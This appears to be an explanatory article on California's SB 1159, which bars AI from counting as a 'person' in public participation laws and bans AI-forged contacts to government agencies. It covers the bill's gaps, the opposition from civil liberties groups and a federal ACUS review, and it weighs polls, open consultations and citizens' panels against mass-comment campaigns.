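On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 1159, the first of these safeguards that ties AI to forged participation. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) shows that no legislator voted against the final version. The sections on public participation in GovBuddy's full text, *SB 1159* (2026), set no starting date, but most California laws signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027.

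The law excludes AI systems from the terms "person" and "member of the public" in seven state laws on matters such as public meetings, government records and rulemaking. It also prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they don't send far more than an ordinary person would, so a resident may ask ChatGPT to draft one letter about the congestion charge.

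Legislators added that protection late. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) noted that AI can help people with disabilities take part, and proposed the exception. The same analysis said that no agency treated AI systems as people, so it was unclear what the main part of the bill would change.

The ban on false representation is likely to matter more, but it has gaps. It applies only when the forger uses AI, which the law defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. It would probably not cover a person who forges 20,000 letters with a mail-merge program, although other laws might apply. In the Southern California case, the company denied using AI, so a prosecutor would first have to prove that it did. The section that creates the ban also sets no penalty.

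Agencies may check for AI with official verification tools, which another state law requires AI companies to provide. These tools may be little help with letters, because the committee's analysis describes them as detecting AI-generated audio, images and video. They look better suited to catching a fake speaker at an online meeting.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill before the committee amended it. They warned that officials had no clear criteria for deciding who was human, and might question commenters or ignore real people by declaring them AI. The exception for personal use answers part of this objection, but the final law still doesn't explain how an agency should decide whether a commenter is human. Californians can now speak at local public meetings under an alias, and an official who demands proof of identity could take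 away that protection.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, is asking how agencies should process public comments. It published the request in October 2026, and replies are due by 28 December, according to PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026). ACUS already has guidance on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, adopted in 2021, before ChatGPT was released (*Adoption of Recommendations*).

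The new project covers how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, including with AI. *ACUS Update* (2026), a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, doesn't mention commenters' use of AI in its description of the project. The full Conference will not take up the recommendations until December 2027 or June 2028, and agencies will be free to ignore them. Any agency that wants separate figures for campaigns or confirmed comments before then will have to work out how to produce them itself.

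### Using polls for opinions and comments for arguments

Even with these safeguards, the city needs a random sample to learn what people who never comment think. If it draws 1,000 residents at random and they all answer, it will know the level of support to within about 3 percentage points. An organised campaign can't change the result by sending more letters, because the city chooses whom to ask.

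Many people invited to take part in a random sample won't answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The sample is still far easier to correct than comments from a consultation open to everyone, because the city knows whom it invited. It can send reminders, compare the age and neighbourhood of those who replied with the rest, and visit some of the people who didn't. An open consultation has no such list. The main drawback is the cost, but even a small city could learn a lot from 400 answers, which give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

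A poll is bad at finding what the city has overlooked. Perhaps one resident in 5,000 knows that the proposed charging hours begin just before the hospital's night shift ends. A sample of 1,000 would probably miss her, and a question asking her to rate her support from 0 to 100 would give her no way to mention it. An open consultation lets her raise the point, which is equally valid whether she or an AI assistant writes it.

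Citizens' panels fall between the two. The city invites a random group of residents, often balanced by age and neighbourhood, to spend several days hearing evidence and discussing the proposal. They can weigh the nurse's point against the cost of changing the hours, which few people would do in a five-minute survey. Members who meet in person also have less opportunity to use an AI assistant to express their views for them.

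A panel is a worse measure of current opinion than a poll. With 100 members, the margin of error would be about 10 points even if everyone invited agreed to come, and people willing to give up several days are unlikely to be typical. The discussion is also meant to change members' minds. If their support rises from 55 to 70 percent, that may indicate how residents would judge the charge after studying it, but most residents haven't studied it. The organisers choose the speakers and briefing papers, so they can tilt the outcome, as a one-sided assistant can.

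The city could combine these methods by opening the consultation first and using the comments to write the poll questions. Once the nurse has raised the problem with the charging hours, the poll can ask how many residents drive to or from work at night and whether they would support the charge with different hours. A campaign could still flood the consultation to get its preferred objection into the poll, but it couldn't control how many of the residents polled agree with it.
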